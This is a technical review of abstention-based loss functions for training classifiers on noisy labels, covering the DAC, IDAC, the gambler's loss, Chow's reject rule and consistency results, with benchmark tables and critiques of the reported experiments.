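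For noise rates up to 30%, the DAC beat the log loss in 10 of 14 comparisons, mostly by small margins. With 500 test images, many of these differences are well within the uncertainty. When Schneider and colleagues flipped no labels, the DAC did worse on both conditions, scoring 91.6% against 93.3% for effusion and 80.1% against 83.4% for an enlarged heart. The results at 50% noise are hard to interpret because flipping half of all yes-or-no labels at random should leave nothing to learn, yet every loss scored well above chance. The actual noise rate was probably lower than 50%.

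They also trained on 10,000 X-rays from the intensive care units of Bonn's university hospital, using labels that a language model had extracted from the written reports. They estimated that about 5% of these labels were wrong. The DAC reached 80.4%, against 78.7% for the log loss and 80.8% for symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to resist label noise that has no abstention class. The test set had only 187 images, so the three results are close to a tie.

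Schneider and colleagues attribute the DAC's mixed results to its rising penalty for abstaining. The DAC abstained on more than 90% of the training data at first and on none by the end, and then overfitted. Their own variant, the IDAC, instead steers the abstention rate towards an estimate of the noise rate. It beat the DAC in 13 of the 14 comparisons and reached 83.8% on the hospital's images. In the simulations it had an advantage, because the estimate was based on the number of labels they had flipped.

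The gain did not carry over to surgical images. Moustafa and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel in frames from cataract operations, after shifting the boundaries of some labelled regions and giving others the wrong class. They scored the networks by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area covered by either, then averaging over the classes. The IDAC scored lower than the plain DAC at every noise rate above zero, both on this dataset and on a second one from abdominal surgery.

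The DAC's advantage over the log loss on the cataract images grew with the noise. The DAC scored 75.3 against the log loss's 76.0 with clean labels, 67.4 against 66.4 at 10% noise, and 60.6 against 52.3 at 25% noise. The abdominal dataset showed the same pattern, with no gain until 12% noise. Moustafa and colleagues tuned each loss for the highest noise rate, which may partly explain why the DAC scored slightly lower on clean labels.

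The underlying loss mattered about as much as abstention. At 25% noise, the Dice loss, which measures the overlap of regions directly, scored 61.0 without abstention, slightly more than the DAC. Adding a form of abstention to it raised the score to 66.4.

Both studies compare a new abstaining loss only with other losses, using the DAC as the older baseline. Schneider and colleagues left out more elaborate methods because they considered it unfair to compare them with a loss that needs only one extra output. These methods include co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, and DivideMix, which discards suspect labels but keeps learning from the images. Anyone who only wants the most accurate classifier needs a comparison with these methods, above all at high noise rates. The DAC's cleaner discards the image along with the label. On CIFAR-100 it removed 87% of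 the photographs, and even perfect cleaning would have reached only 58.5% accuracy, a limit that does not apply to methods that keep the images.

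## How much should the model be allowed to abstain?

Thulasidasan and colleagues show in their second lemma that, with a constant penalty, the DAC's abstention rate tends to either zero or one, so it does not stay useful for long.

Abstention can fall to zero as training continues. The probability of abstaining on an example, r, rises only while α is below the threshold (1 − r)·ℓ. Training never lowers the label's score, and every rise in that score lowers the threshold. Thulasidasan concludes that the threshold must eventually drop below α, after which the model abstains less and less. The formula for the best r, 1 − α/ℓ, gives the same result. With α = 1, the best r falls from 0.78 to zero as the network raises the label's renormalised probability from 0.01 to 0.37. The argument assumes that the network can eventually fit every label, including the wrong ones, which large image networks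 usually can.

The opposite happens when α is close to zero. With α = 0.01 and a label to which the model assigns probability 0.1, the best r is 0.996, and the size of the gradient on the label's score drops from 0.90 to 0.004. The model still learns, but about 230 times more slowly, so in practice it keeps abstaining.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tried 20 fixed values of α, from 0.014 to 3.02, on data with 10% of the labels corrupted, and the network ended up abstaining on either all of the data or none of it. In the smudge experiment, networks with a fixed α did not keep abstaining on the smudged images. Their abstention rates dropped steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when the training plan halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The researchers suggest that smaller steps let the network find the more complicated boundaries needed to fit random labels. Accuracy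 on the validation images also fell once the network began memorising these labels.

### The DAC's schedule

Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore change α during training:

1. Train without abstention for some epochs. In the smudge runs this warm-up took 20 of the 200 epochs.
2. During the warm-up, compute the threshold (1 − r)·ℓ on every batch and keep a moving average, in which the newest batch counts for 5%.
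3. At the end of the warm-up, set α to this average divided by 64.
4. Raise α by the same amount after every epoch, so that it reaches a chosen final value at the end of training.

If the moving average is 1.28 nats after 20 epochs and the chosen final value of α is 1, α starts at 0.02 and rises by about 0.005 per epoch.

| Epoch | α | Abstaining lowers the loss if the label's renormalised probability is below |
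|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 65 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 110 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 155 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

At first, abstaining gives a lower loss on every example except those whose labels the network already predicts with near certainty. Total abstention cannot last, because the penalty for abstaining keeps rising. In the smudge runs, abstention fell to about 10%, the share of smudged images, between epochs 120 and 150.

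However, nothing in the schedule keeps abstention at that level. The penalty keeps rising and the loss on the wrong labels keeps falling, and both reduce abstention. When the learning rate halved again at epoch 160, the network began to memorise the random labels. Thulasidasan found that abstention on CIFAR-10 eventually fell to zero under this schedule at various levels of label noise.

The DAC's abstention rate passes through a good value as it falls to zero, and someone has to identify when that happens. Thulasidasan and colleagues use their clean validation set for this, as they do when cleaning data, but a project with noisy data may not have enough clean labels.

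### Holding abstention at a target

In the dissertation, Thulasidasan replaces the schedule with a PID controller. After each batch, the controller measures the share of examples on which the network abstains, smooths this over recent batches and compares it with a target. It lowers α if the share is below the target and raises α if the share is above it. The size of the change depends on the current gap, the sum of past gaps and how quickly the gap is changing.

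With a target abstention rate of 10%, the network in the smudged-image experiment reached the target after about 60 epochs and stayed there until epoch 200, still abstaining on almost exactly the right images. In the monkey experiment, it did as well as the scheduled DAC at its best epoch, without anyone having to choose when to stop training.

The controller fixes how many examples the network abstains on, but some of those examples may have correct labels. With 60% label noise, about 80% of the images the network abstained on had corrupted labels. At that rate, if it abstained on 600 of 1,000 images, 480 of those would have corrupted labels. The remaining 120 corrupted labels would be among the 400 images it kept, so 30% of the kept images would be mislabeled.

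The best abstention target isn't always the noise rate. In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, Barnes and Barnes use a similar controller on synthetic climate data, with targets from 5% to 95%. At a target of 90% and a batch size of 32, the network learns from only about three samples per batch and abstention becomes unstable, so they adjust α using six batches at a time. In one experiment, they gave 5% of the samples random wrong labels. Their best networks did about as well as ordinary networks trained without those samples, but only when the networks abstained on 20% to 60% of the test data, far more than the share of wrong labels.

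Another option is to tune for accuracy, as Dhaubhadel and colleagues do by adjusting a separate α for each question about a pathology report. This makes sense for a classifier that hands difficult reports to a person, but it doesn't show how many training labels are wrong.

When labels are noisy, the natural target for the abstention rate is the noise rate, which takes fairly little work to estimate. Thulasidasan calculates that checking about 380 random examples by hand gives the noise rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is. If the true rate is 5%, the same sample gives it to within about two points. This assumes that the person checking can tell which labels are wrong.

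### Putting the noise estimate into the loss

The informed deep abstaining classifier (IDAC) of Schneider and colleagues needs no controller, because its loss includes the noise estimate:

L = (1 − r)·ℓ + α·(η̃ − η̂)²

Here η̃ is the estimated noise rate and η̂ is the average abstention probability over the current batch. The penalty grows when the network abstains either more or less than the estimate. After the warm-up, α stays constant.

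This changes the best r for a single example. In the average loss of a batch, the slope with respect to one example's r is proportional to

2α·(η̂ − η̃) − ℓ

Abstaining on the example therefore lowers the loss if ℓ exceeds 2α·(η̂ − η̃). In a large batch, this threshold hardly depends on the example's own r, so the best choice is to abstain completely on examples whose ℓ is above it and not at all on those below. If the network could set every r freely, the IDAC would discard a proportion of examples close to the estimate, choosing those with the highest loss. The DAC reduces their influence more gradually.

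The formula also implies that the network abstains somewhat more than the estimate. If the example at the threshold has ℓ = 0.4, the excess is 20 percentage points with α = 1 and 2 points with α = 10. This fits the results of Schneider and colleagues, who found that abstention started above the estimate, approached it during training, and was higher with a lower α. The lower α also reduced overfitting, but at 30% noise α = 10 gave slightly better results before overfitting set in.

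A batch also needs to be large enough to contain roughly the expected share of wrong labels. At 5% noise, about a fifth of batches of 32 images contain no wrong labels, but the penalty still pushes the model to abstain on 5% of the images in those batches. Schneider and colleagues recommend large batches and use 512 images per batch.

The table shows their AUROC scores, in per cent, on public chest X-rays. Symmetric cross-entropy is the noise-resistant loss without an abstention class.

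| Condition | Flipped labels | Log loss | Symmetric cross-entropy | DAC | IDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0% | 93.3 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 5% | 91.6 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Pleural effusion | 15% | 91.3 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Pleural effusion | 30% | 88.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Enlarged heart | 0% | 83.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Enlarged heart | 5% | 81.1 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
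| Enlarged heart | 15% | 73.7 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Enlarged heart | 30% | 67.0 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |

The IDAC had the highest score at six of the seven noise levels for each condition, but many of the differences are small. Its 95% confidence intervals are about four points wide for effusion and eight for an enlarged heart. On enlarged hearts, it scored 86.5 with 1% of labels flipped and 84.1 with none flipped, which gives an idea of how much chance affects these figures. The IDAC clearly avoids the DAC's drop in score when the labels are nearly clean. With a noise estimate of 0.5%, its loss gives little incentive to abstain on most of the data, as the DAC does early on.

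The X-rays from Bonn's university hospital are a more realistic test because the noise estimate of 5% came from earlier checks. Those checks found that 4.3% of labels taken from the written reports disagreed with the images, and that the language model misread another 1.2%. The IDAC had a higher AUROC than the DAC (83.8% against 80.4%) and a higher balanced accuracy, which gives diseased and healthy patients equal weight. Its balanced accuracy was 76.4%, against 72.4% for the DAC and 71.5% for the log loss. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive because the test set is so small.

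### Abstention with other losses

Moustafa and colleagues extend the idea to any loss L_X:

L = (1 − r)·L_X + α·|log((1 − η̃)/(1 − r))|

The penalty is zero when r equals the estimated noise rate and grows on either side. With η̃ = 0, it becomes the DAC's penalty. After a warm-up of L epochs, α at epoch e of E is

α = α_final·((e − L)/(E − L))^γ

α rises linearly when γ = 1, but when γ = 3 it is only an eighth of its final value halfway through, so the penalty for abstaining stays low for longer.

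This penalty uses the same estimate as the IDAC's but applies to each pixel separately. The IDAC's penalty depends on the average over a batch, so some examples can have r near one and the rest near zero. With the new penalty, when r is below η̃, both terms of the loss favour more abstention, and above η̃ the balance is the same as in the DAC. The best r is therefore the larger of η̃ and 1 − α/L_X, which means that every pixel gets an r of at least η̃, however plausible its label.

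Moustafa and colleagues build three losses this way. GAC uses generalised cross-entropy, which has a maximum value, and SAC uses symmetric cross-entropy. The third, ADS, uses the Dice loss, which for each class is

1 − 2·(pixels in both regions)/(pixels in predicted region + pixels in labelled region)

If both regions have 100 pixels and share 80, the loss is 0.2. This loss is computed over the whole region, so there is no per-pixel loss for 1 − r to reduce. ADS therefore uses a small separate output layer to compute one abstention probability per class for each image, and it uses a separate noise estimate for each class. ADS can ignore a badly traced surgical instrument while still learning from the rest of the frame, but it can't ignore just the part of the outline that is wrong.

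The experiments used 4,670 frames from cataract operations and 1,430 from abdominal surgery. Moustafa and colleagues tested five levels of simulated noise on each dataset and trained every network with five random seeds. The scores below measure overlap, as in the earlier comparison of the DAC and IDAC on these images. Each cell gives the score without abstention, then with it.

| Dataset | Noise | Generalised cross-entropy / GAC | Symmetric cross-entropy / SAC | Dice / ADS |
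|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0% | 73.5 / 73.8 | 75.4 / 75.8 | 76.5 / 77.0 |
| Cataract | 10% | 64.8 / 64.2 | 65.9 / 67.3 | 66.5 / 71.1 |
| Cataract | 25% | 55.7 / 59.5 | 55.1 / 61.3 | 61.0 / 66.4 |
| Abdominal | 0% | 35.1 / 32.3 | 32.8 / 33.9 | 31.3 / 30.1 |
| Abdominal | 15% | 14.1 / 20.0 | 15.3 / 15.9 | 14.7 / 18.1 |

The strongest result is the 5.35-point lead of ADS over the Dice loss on cataract images at 25% noise. The standard deviations across seeds were only 0.67 and 1.41 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But abstention lowered the score in 8 of the 36 comparisons, all at low or moderate noise, so Moustafa and colleagues overstate their results when they write that their losses "consistently and significantly outperform" the versions without abstention.

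The design also favours abstention at high noise, because Moustafa and colleagues tuned the losses there and the abstaining versions had at least three extra settings to tune. However, GAC and SAC kept the settings chosen for their base losses, which probably hurt their performance a little. All the noise was simulated, and real annotators may make different mistakes. The experiments also don't show whether the noise estimate itself helps, because the new losses changed the schedule too, and none of them combined the new penalty with the log loss.

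In one plot, for cataract images with 15% noise, the DAC's abstention rate fell to zero, while GAC's settled at about 15%. With the settings used, GAC's base loss can never exceed 2, while α rises to 3, so from about epoch 43 of 50 the best r is exactly 0.15 for every pixel, whether or not its label is correct. If the plotted rate is the average abstention probability, it would settle at 15% even if the network could no longer tell mislabelled pixels from correctly labelled ones.

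### When the noise estimate is wrong

Schneider and colleagues leave the effect of inaccurate estimates to future work, and Moustafa and colleagues list their reliance on an estimate as a limitation. The formulas give some idea of the effect.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, each with a higher loss than any correctly labelled image, and α is large enough to keep the IDAC's abstention rate close to its estimate of the noise rate. If the estimate is 5%, the IDAC abstains on 50 of the mislabelled images and learns from the other 50. If it is 20%, the IDAC abstains on all 100, along with the 100 correctly labelled images that have the highest loss. These correctly labelled images are the unusual or difficult ones, and when r is close to one, the loss barely moves the network towards their labels, so it may take a long time to learn them.

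The penalty of Moustafa and colleagues is less sensitive to the noise estimate, but, oddly, a higher estimate makes the loss discriminate less against wrong labels, because it reduces the weight of the correct ones too. Suppose α is 1, a wrong label has a loss of 4.6, and the correct labels have losses low enough for their best r to be η̃. The wrong label then has 22% of the weight of a correct one with an estimate of zero, 29% with an estimate of 25%, and 43% with an estimate of 50%. The estimate may still help, because abstention grows slowly from a very small r, and this penalty keeps r well above zero.

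Experiments on methods that select low-loss examples suggest that a wrong estimate of the noise rate can hurt performance. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) tested three methods that need to know the noise rate, giving them an estimate of 50% when the true rate was 70%. All three did worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with the correct rate. Overestimating the rate may be safer. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) points out that overestimating leaves fewer but cleaner examples, although accuracy may fall if the method discards too many useful labels.

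*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) adds that the noise rate is hard to estimate accurately when the noise depends on the input. Checking a random sample by hand still gives the overall rate, whatever the cause of the errors. But with an overall rate of 10%, the errors could be spread evenly across the images, or nearly all of them could be in a few blurred ones. The IDAC can adapt to the second case because it constrains only the average abstention over a batch. Moustafa and colleagues' penalty starts from the same 10% for every pixel unless someone supplies separate estimates, such as the per-class estimates that ADS requires.

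## Do these losses abstain in the right cases?

The standard account of when a classifier should refuse to answer comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs d. If the most probable class has probability π, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − π. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − π is larger than d, which gives Chow's rule:

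abstain if the best class has probability below 1 − d

If a doctor's time costs a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis, d is 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when its best guess has at least an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) follows most of the literature in keeping d below 0.5, so that a classifier abstains whenever its best guess is probably wrong.

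Chow's rule depends only on the probability of the most likely class, because it penalizes all wrong answers equally. It also needs the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals. Noisy training labels are an obvious source of inaccurate estimates.

### The DAC follows entropy

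The best abstention probability for a single example, 1 − α/ℓ, assumes one input with one label. But a network has to give the same r to all inputs that it cannot tell apart, and these may have different labels. Suppose class k makes up a share π_k of those labels, and the network gives it a renormalised probability s_k. The average DAC loss is then

(1 − r)·Σ π_k·log(1/s_k) + α·log(1/(1 − r))

The network can choose the s_k independently of r. The sum is smallest when each s_k equals π_k, and its value there is the entropy of the labels given the input, H = Σ π_k·log(1/π_k). Entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are. It is zero if they all agree and log K if all K classes are equally common. What remains is the single-example problem with H in place of ℓ, so

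r = max(0, 1 − α/H)

This is not Chow's rule, as a few cases with α = 1 show.

| Labels given to similar inputs | Chance that the best guess is wrong | H | Best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two classes, 0.6 and 0.4 | 40% | 0.67 | 0 |
| One class 0.6, the rest spread over nine | 40% | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| One class 0.7, the rest spread over nine | 30% | 1.27 | 0.21 |
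| Ten classes, 0.1 each | 90% | 2.30 | 0.57 |

The second and third inputs are equally risky to answer, but the DAC abstains only on the third. It handles the first and fourth worse, abstaining partly on the fourth, where its best guess is right 70% of the time, and not at all on the first, which is a coin flip. Lowering α does not correct this order. Once α is below 0.69, the DAC also begins to abstain on the first input, but it still abstains more on the fourth.

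A classifier that picks the most probable output refuses only when r exceeds the best class's share of the remaining probability, not whenever r is positive. This requires H to be above α·(1 + π). The third input falls just short, with r at 0.36 and the best class at 0.39. The decision still depends on entropy, so the classifier can refuse inputs in the wrong order.

With only two classes, the DAC and Chow's rule rank inputs in the same order, because entropy falls steadily as the probability of the more likely class rises from 0.5 to 1. The rankings can differ when there are many classes and some are easily confused. If half the reports on a certain kind of tumour have one label and half have an overlapping one, an ideal DAC with α = 1 answers all of them and gets half wrong.

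### Random errors look the same from the input

The entropy rule also explains why the abstention output cannot identify unstructured noise. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are redrawn uniformly at random, a tenth of the redrawn labels will match the true class, so each photograph has its true label with probability 0.64 and each other label with probability 0.04. The entropy is 1.44 nats and the best r, with α = 1, is 0.31 for every photograph, whether its label is right or wrong.

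Chow's rule does no better, since it too depends only on the distribution of labels given the input. A real network can single out wrong labels only through its training dynamics. While a wrong label still has a high loss, it raises the abstention score for its photograph, and a large network may learn to abstain on that one photograph before it memorises the label. Dhaubhadel and colleagues point out that real label noise is a mixture of structured and unstructured errors, so wrong labels can't be identified perfectly in practice.

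*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) puts the training dynamics into the loss itself. It keeps a running average, t, of the probability that the network has given to each example's label, and trains on

L = −t·log p − (1 − t)·log r

The pull on the label's score is t − p, where t is the label's target and p is its predicted probability. If the network has given "dog" an average probability of 0.01 on the mislabelled cat, the pull towards "dog" cannot exceed 0.01, and the other 0.99 of the target goes to abstention. The pull towards a correct label is also weak if the network is slow to learn it. Unlike the DAC, this loss gives the abstention class an explicit target for every example.

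### The gambler's loss

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derive an abstention loss from betting on horses. A gambler divides a fortune of 1 among the horses and may keep part of it, r, in reserve. The winning horse pays o for each unit staked on it. With p staked on the winner, the gambler ends the race with o·p + r. Over many races the fortune grows fastest if the gambler maximises the average logarithm of this amount. In a classifier the horses are the classes and the winner is the label. Leaving out the constant log o, the loss is

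L = −log(p + r/o)

The DAC penalizes abstention, whereas the gambler's loss gives each unit of reserved probability a fixed partial credit of 1/o, whatever the label. The payoff o has to lie between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1, abstaining would earn more credit than a certain and correct prediction. Above the number of classes, spreading probability equally over the classes would always earn more than abstaining, so the model would never have a reason to abstain.

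If no class has a probability above 1/o, no bet has a positive expected return, and the best choice is to keep everything. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this for two classes, and the betting argument extends it to more. The threshold for full abstention is exactly that of Chow's rule with

d = 1 − 1/o

A payoff of 1.25 thus corresponds to d = 0.2. When the best class has a probability π above the threshold, the best reserve is

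r = o·(1 − π)/(o − 1)

The probability held in reserve, r, falls from one at the threshold to zero when the label is certain. With o = 1.25 and π = 0.9, r is still 0.5, although the model would answer under Chow's rule. Only an r close to one counts as a refusal under the theorem. In practice, Ziyin and colleagues choose the cut-off for r on a validation set.

This formula assumes that the gambler bets on only one class, which is always best for payoffs up to 2. With higher payoffs, betting on a second class can be worthwhile. If o is 5 and the labels split 0.6 to 0.4 between two classes, the gambler bets everything on those two and reserves nothing. If the 0.4 is instead spread over nine classes, the best reserve is 0.5. A high payoff therefore brings back the DAC's mistake of treating two equally risky inputs differently.

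A lower payoff o makes the reserve worth more, so it encourages abstention. *Learning Not to Learn* mistakenly states in one sentence of its background section that a higher payoff (written there as λ) encourages abstention. This contradicts its own theorems and the original paper.

Ziyin and colleagues argue that the gambler's loss is useful mainly because it leads the network to learn better internal features. They note that one can calculate the best reserve from an ordinary classifier's probabilities without training on the new loss. In a small test, they trained a network to separate two overlapping clouds of points and then showed it a third cloud, far from both. Rejecting points in order of prediction entropy, highest first, removed most other points before the new cloud. The network trained on the gambler's loss rejected the new cloud about as readily as the points on the boundary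 between the first two. Chow's rule does not determine whether to reject such inputs, because the training data contain no labels for anything like them.

### How strongly each loss suppresses a wrong label

The slopes of the gambler's loss explain why it might resist label noise better than the DAC. Write W for p + r/o, the total credit. Then the pull on the label's score is

pull = p·(1 − W)/W

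and the abstention score rises whenever the label's renormalised probability s is below 1/o. With no reserve, W equals p and the pull is 1 − p, as under the log loss. A small reserve is enough to change this for an implausible label, because the credit from the reserve soon outweighs the credit from the label. The table gives the pull towards "dog" on the mislabelled cat, with s = 0.01 and all the other ordinary probability on "cat".

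| Loss | Pull at r = 0.1 | Pull at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, α = 1 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Gambler's loss, o = 9.99 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Gambler's loss, o = 1.02 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The log loss would give 0.99. The DAC reduces the pull roughly in proportion to r, while the gambler's loss with a low payoff almost removes it.

The drawback is that a low payoff can stop the network from learning at the start of training. With ten classes, an untrained network gives every label s = 0.1, which is below 1/o for any payoff under 10. Abstention then rises on the whole dataset, and as r approaches one, p and the training signal from every label approach zero. On MNIST with half the labels corrupted, the theorem would allow payoffs down to about 2, but *Learning Not to Learn* reports that learning almost failed at payoffs below 8.2. The theorem describes the best final state, which training does not reach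 at these lower payoffs.

### When to stop, and what to pay

*Learning Not to Learn* divides training on noisy labels into three stages. The model first learns the common patterns, then enters a "gap" stage in which the training loss levels off and test accuracy peaks, and finally memorises the wrong labels. On MNIST with 50% noise, the loss in the gap stage is about 0.5 on correct labels and 2.5 on wrong ones.

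The best time to stop is during the gap stage, and the theory predicts the training loss at that point. If a network treats all photographs of a class alike and a share a of the labels is correct, its best average loss is

H(a) + (1 − a)·log(o − 1)

where H(a) is the entropy of the split between right and wrong labels. With half the labels correct and o = 9.99, this is 1.79 nats. One stops when the training loss reaches that value, so no validation set is necessary, but one does need the noise rate. A five-point error in the rate shifts the target by about 0.11 nats here.

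With ten classes and a payoff near 10, this formula nearly equals the entropy of the labels given the input, which is also the average log loss of an ordinary network that has learned the classes but none of the exceptions. The stopping rule should therefore work without an abstention class too, but the paper doesn't test this.

The second proposal is to choose the payoff automatically, separately for each example and at every step:

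o = 1/Σ s_k²

This measures how many classes still have substantial probability under the network. It is 10 when all ten are equally probable and about 1 when one class has nearly all the probability. The reasoning is that a gambler who believes in the current bets should expect to break even.

If we treat the payoff as fixed within a step, abstention rises when s is below Σ s_k², the average probability the network would give to labels drawn from its own predictions. At the start both are 0.1, so nothing pushes the network to abstain. Once it is 99% sure of "cat", the payoff has fallen to 1.02, and s for the label "dog" is far below the threshold, so abstention rises. The payoff starts at a value that lets the network learn and becomes strict only for photographs where the network already favours some classes over others.

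### What the gambler's loss achieved

The experiments in *Learning Not to Learn* used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The table shows each method's test accuracy in per cent after training on randomly corrupted labels. Only Co-teaching+, a refinement of the two-network method co-teaching, received the true noise rate.

| Data | Noise | Log loss | Co-teaching+ | Generalised cross-entropy | Gambler's, fixed payoff | Gambler's, automatic payoff |
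|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 95.1 | 88.0 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 50% | 74.1 | 87.2 | 97.8 | 80.8 | 98.2 |
| MNIST | 80% | 21.7 | 63.8 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 52.7 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 41.1 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65% | 31.8 | 42.5 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 45.6 |
| IMDB | 20% | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| IMDB | 30% | 54.6 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 62.2 |

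The most striking result is the rise in accuracy from 21.7% to 95.0% on MNIST at 80% noise. A fixed payoff achieves about a third of that gain, and the automatic payoff adds the rest. Excluding CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, the gambler's loss with a fixed payoff beat the log loss in five of eleven comparisons, lost five and tied one. It never lost by more than a point, but it gained 7 to 25 points on MNIST at 50% noise or more, and 5 points on IMDB at 30%. The paper's claim that simply using the loss improves on ordinary training therefore holds mainly at high noise rates, and not on CIFAR-10.

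The baselines are low throughout. CIFAR-10 accuracy is about 52% for every method at 20% noise, because the network has two convolutional layers. By comparison, Thulasidasan and colleagues' ResNet-34 reached 85% with ordinary training at 40% noise. Co-teaching+ scores seven points below the log loss on MNIST at 20% noise, which suggests it was poorly implemented or configured. It seems to have worked properly on IMDB, where it beat the gambler's loss at all four noise rates.

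The comparison also puts the log loss at a disadvantage because the table gives results after a fixed number of epochs, when the network has had time to memorise the wrong labels. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs at 80% noise, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy before it began to memorise. Stopping training at the right time might therefore recover most of the gain without abstention.

*Learning Not to Learn* compares its stopping rule with stopping on a validation set. On MNIST at 80% noise, it reports 93.5% accuracy for its own rule and 21.1% for validation stopping. But the validation runs lasted 117 epochs on average, so validation stopping must have missed the early peak in accuracy. The IMDB scores for the paper's own rule also differ between tables, with 65.3% in one and 71.6% in another at 20% noise.

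The automatic payoff also helped when each wrong label was the next class in order. With 30% of labels wrong in this way, it raised accuracy from 72.1% to 98.6% on MNIST and from 47.7% to 54.8% on CIFAR-10. With 45% wrong on MNIST, it reached 72.8%, slightly below Co-teaching+ at 74.5%.

A plot of abstention probabilities on MNIST comes closest to showing whether the loss abstains in the right cases. The probabilities were below 0.5 for correctly labelled training images and higher for mislabelled ones. *Learning Not to Learn* attributes this to the higher entropy of mislabelled images. This explanation cannot hold for random noise, because the entropy given the input is the same for both groups. The difference must come from training dynamics, with the network memorizing individual images.

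### What consistency theory guarantees

The DAC began as a way of training on noisy labels, whereas learning theorists usually start from Chow's loss, which is 1 for an error and d for an abstention. Gradient descent cannot minimise this loss directly, because it is piecewise constant and gives no useful gradient. Theorists therefore look for a smooth surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent, or calibrated, if minimising it leads to Chow's rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. With more than two classes, the DAC loss is not consistent, since no α makes it follow Chow's rule.

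Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, study consistent losses with an extra class. The best-known one, which Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020, is

L = −log p − (1 − d)·log r

Every example counts once towards its label and 1 − d times towards abstention. The loss is minimized when each class has probability π_k/(2 − d) and the abstention class has probability (1 − d)/(2 − d). Abstention is therefore the most probable output exactly when the largest π_k is below 1 − d, as Chow's rule requires.

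But this loss does not protect the network from a wrong label. The negative gradient on the label's score is 1 − (2 − d)·p, which for the mislabelled cat is about 0.99, the same as under the log loss. A network trained with this loss can therefore abstain well at test time and still fit wrong labels during training.

Mao and colleagues also prove bounds that hold before training reaches the minimum. For this loss, if the model family contains the best solution and the average loss is within t of its lowest value, the expected penalty is within √(2·(2 − d)·t) of the best possible. With d = 0.2 and t = 0.01, the bound is 0.19, almost the penalty for refusing every input. With t = 0.0001, it is 0.019. The guarantee is informative only when training comes very close to the optimum. In the experiments of Charoenphakdee and colleagues, classifiers trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss refused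 more often than those trained with other methods, which sometimes made the results worse.

An alternative is to train a separate function, a rejector, that decides when to refuse. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri introduced this form in 2016, arguing that thresholds on a classifier's confidence are generally not optimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, give an example in which a rejector also does better than an extra class. The points lie in a disc divided by a line. On one side both labels are equally likely at every point, and on the other a second line separates the two classes. A linear classifier with a linear rejector can represent the ideal solution, but a linear score for an extra class cannot, because it would have to exceed the larger of the two class scores everywhere on the first side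 and stay below it on the second. The example matters less for deep networks, which can learn a more complicated score.

For more than two classes, *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) proves that the ordinary log loss with a confidence threshold is calibrated, so consistency alone doesn't justify adding an abstention output. The 2024 paper settled the open question of whether a consistent loss exists for a separate rejector by finding several. It also shows that many natural candidates are not consistent, including one built on the multi-class exponential loss. A two-stage method, which trains the classifier first and then a rejector for it, beat the extra-class losses on three image datasets.

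### The guarantees are about the training labels

All these results assume that the training examples and test cases come from the same distribution. If the training labels are noisy, the results guarantee that the classifier will abstain correctly when its task is to predict noisy labels.

Suppose there are two classes, every image is unmistakable, and 25% of the training labels are flipped at random. The correct class then has a probability of 0.75 among the training labels. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule requires a probability of at least 0.8 to answer, so a perfectly consistent method abstains on every image and incurs a loss of 0.2 on each, whereas answering them all would have incurred no loss. If we know that the flip rate is the same for all images, we can correct the threshold. A true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 in the noisy labels, so the corrected setting for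 training is d = 0.35.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested several methods with 25% of the labels flipped and found that noise made some of them worse than refusing every input. Their own method with a sigmoid loss did best in most cases. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, so the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reviews proofs that such losses resist symmetric noise in ordinary classification, but those proofs do not apply to the threshold for refusing. The sigmoid version is calibrated, so in the ideal case it would also follow Chow's rule for the noisy labels.

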